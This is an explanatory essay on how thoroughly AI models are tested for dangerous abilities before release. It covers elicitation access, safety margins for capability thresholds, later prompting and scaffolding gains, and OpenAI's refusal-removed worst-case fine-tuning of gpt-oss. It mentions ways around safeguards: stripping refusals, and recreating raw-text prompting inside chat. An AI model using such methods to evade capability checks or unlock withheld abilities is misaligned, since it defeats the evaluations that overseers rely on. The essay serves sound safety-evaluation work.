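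To judge how thorough the tests were, readers would need to know not only who ran them but also whether the testers had a helpful-only model, whether the filters were off, how much time they had and whether they could train the model. For its 2024 study, METR was unusual in having access to GPT-4's base model, but it could train models only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It thought full access to the parameters might have produced much better results.

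Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train their models on correct examples from a test before relying on the score. A company can do this more easily than an outsider because it controls the parameters. But it also benefits from a result that lets it release the model, so outside testers need enough access to repeat the work.

### Limits that later discoveries can overtake

Companies sometimes base a model's safeguards on its test results. For example, they may require stricter controls for a model that scores above a certain level. If people later find a better way to use a model that scored below that level, it may cross it without any change to its parameters.

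*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes five ways to improve a trained model. People can give it new tools, find better prompts, build software that organises its work, choose among several answers, or create better data for further training. The researchers compared these improvements by estimating how much extra training computation would have had the same effect.

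In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak points out that Google's paper on writing out intermediate steps appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and concludes that reliable testing before release may not be possible. AI Dungeon players had found the technique much sooner, but only after people outside OpenAI could use GPT-3.

Better tools, prompts and selection of actions raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 30% to 38% on METR's tasks, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. To allow for such improvements, METR proposed that companies add a safety margin to their limits. Suppose a company requires strict controls for any model that can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its new model completes 38%. Two later improvements of eight points each would take the model to 54%. With a margin of 15 points, the company would apply the controls to any model that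 scored at least 35%.

These numbers are only illustrative, and METR found no easy way to make a much larger improvement to a model that OpenAI had already trained well. The right margin depends on how much work the testers have done. A company that has tried one prompt needs a larger margin than a company that has trained a helpful-only model on good examples and tested it with several kinds of software.

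A very large margin also has drawbacks. Since no test can prove that an ability is absent, a rule that required such proof would prevent every release. It is more useful to test whether a group with the skills, time and money of a likely attacker could find the ability. The result could still be wrong, but testers can match their effort to the threat.

If an ability appears only when a model continues raw text, people who only have a chat window may not be able to use it. But that protection could disappear if someone stole the model's parameters or found a way to recreate the raw-text format inside a chat. dynomight did the latter with chess, where GPT-4o improved when it had to repeat the game before choosing a move. A company shouldn't assume that an ability is out of reach just because the usual chat prompts don't reveal it.

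Providers of hosted models can respond to a new discovery by testing again and changing a filter, a rule or the level of access. They can't make these changes to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so they need to test more thoroughly before release. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI played the part of a well-resourced attacker on its own gpt-oss models. It removed their tendency to refuse and used its best internal reinforcement learning methods to improve them in biology and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, it also briefly tried supervised examples and agent software, but found that these had little effect.

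This is a much better test for an open release than asking the finished chat model for help and counting its refusals. But it only estimates what OpenAI could achieve with its 2025 methods, and later methods may work better on the same parameters.

Outsiders have fewer opportunities to repeat this kind of test on commercial models now that OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning. Kane and colleagues suggest companies could adapt their fine-tuning services to let auditors do limited training without seeing a model's parameters. A company could offer this to approved testers even if it ended fine-tuning for ordinary customers.
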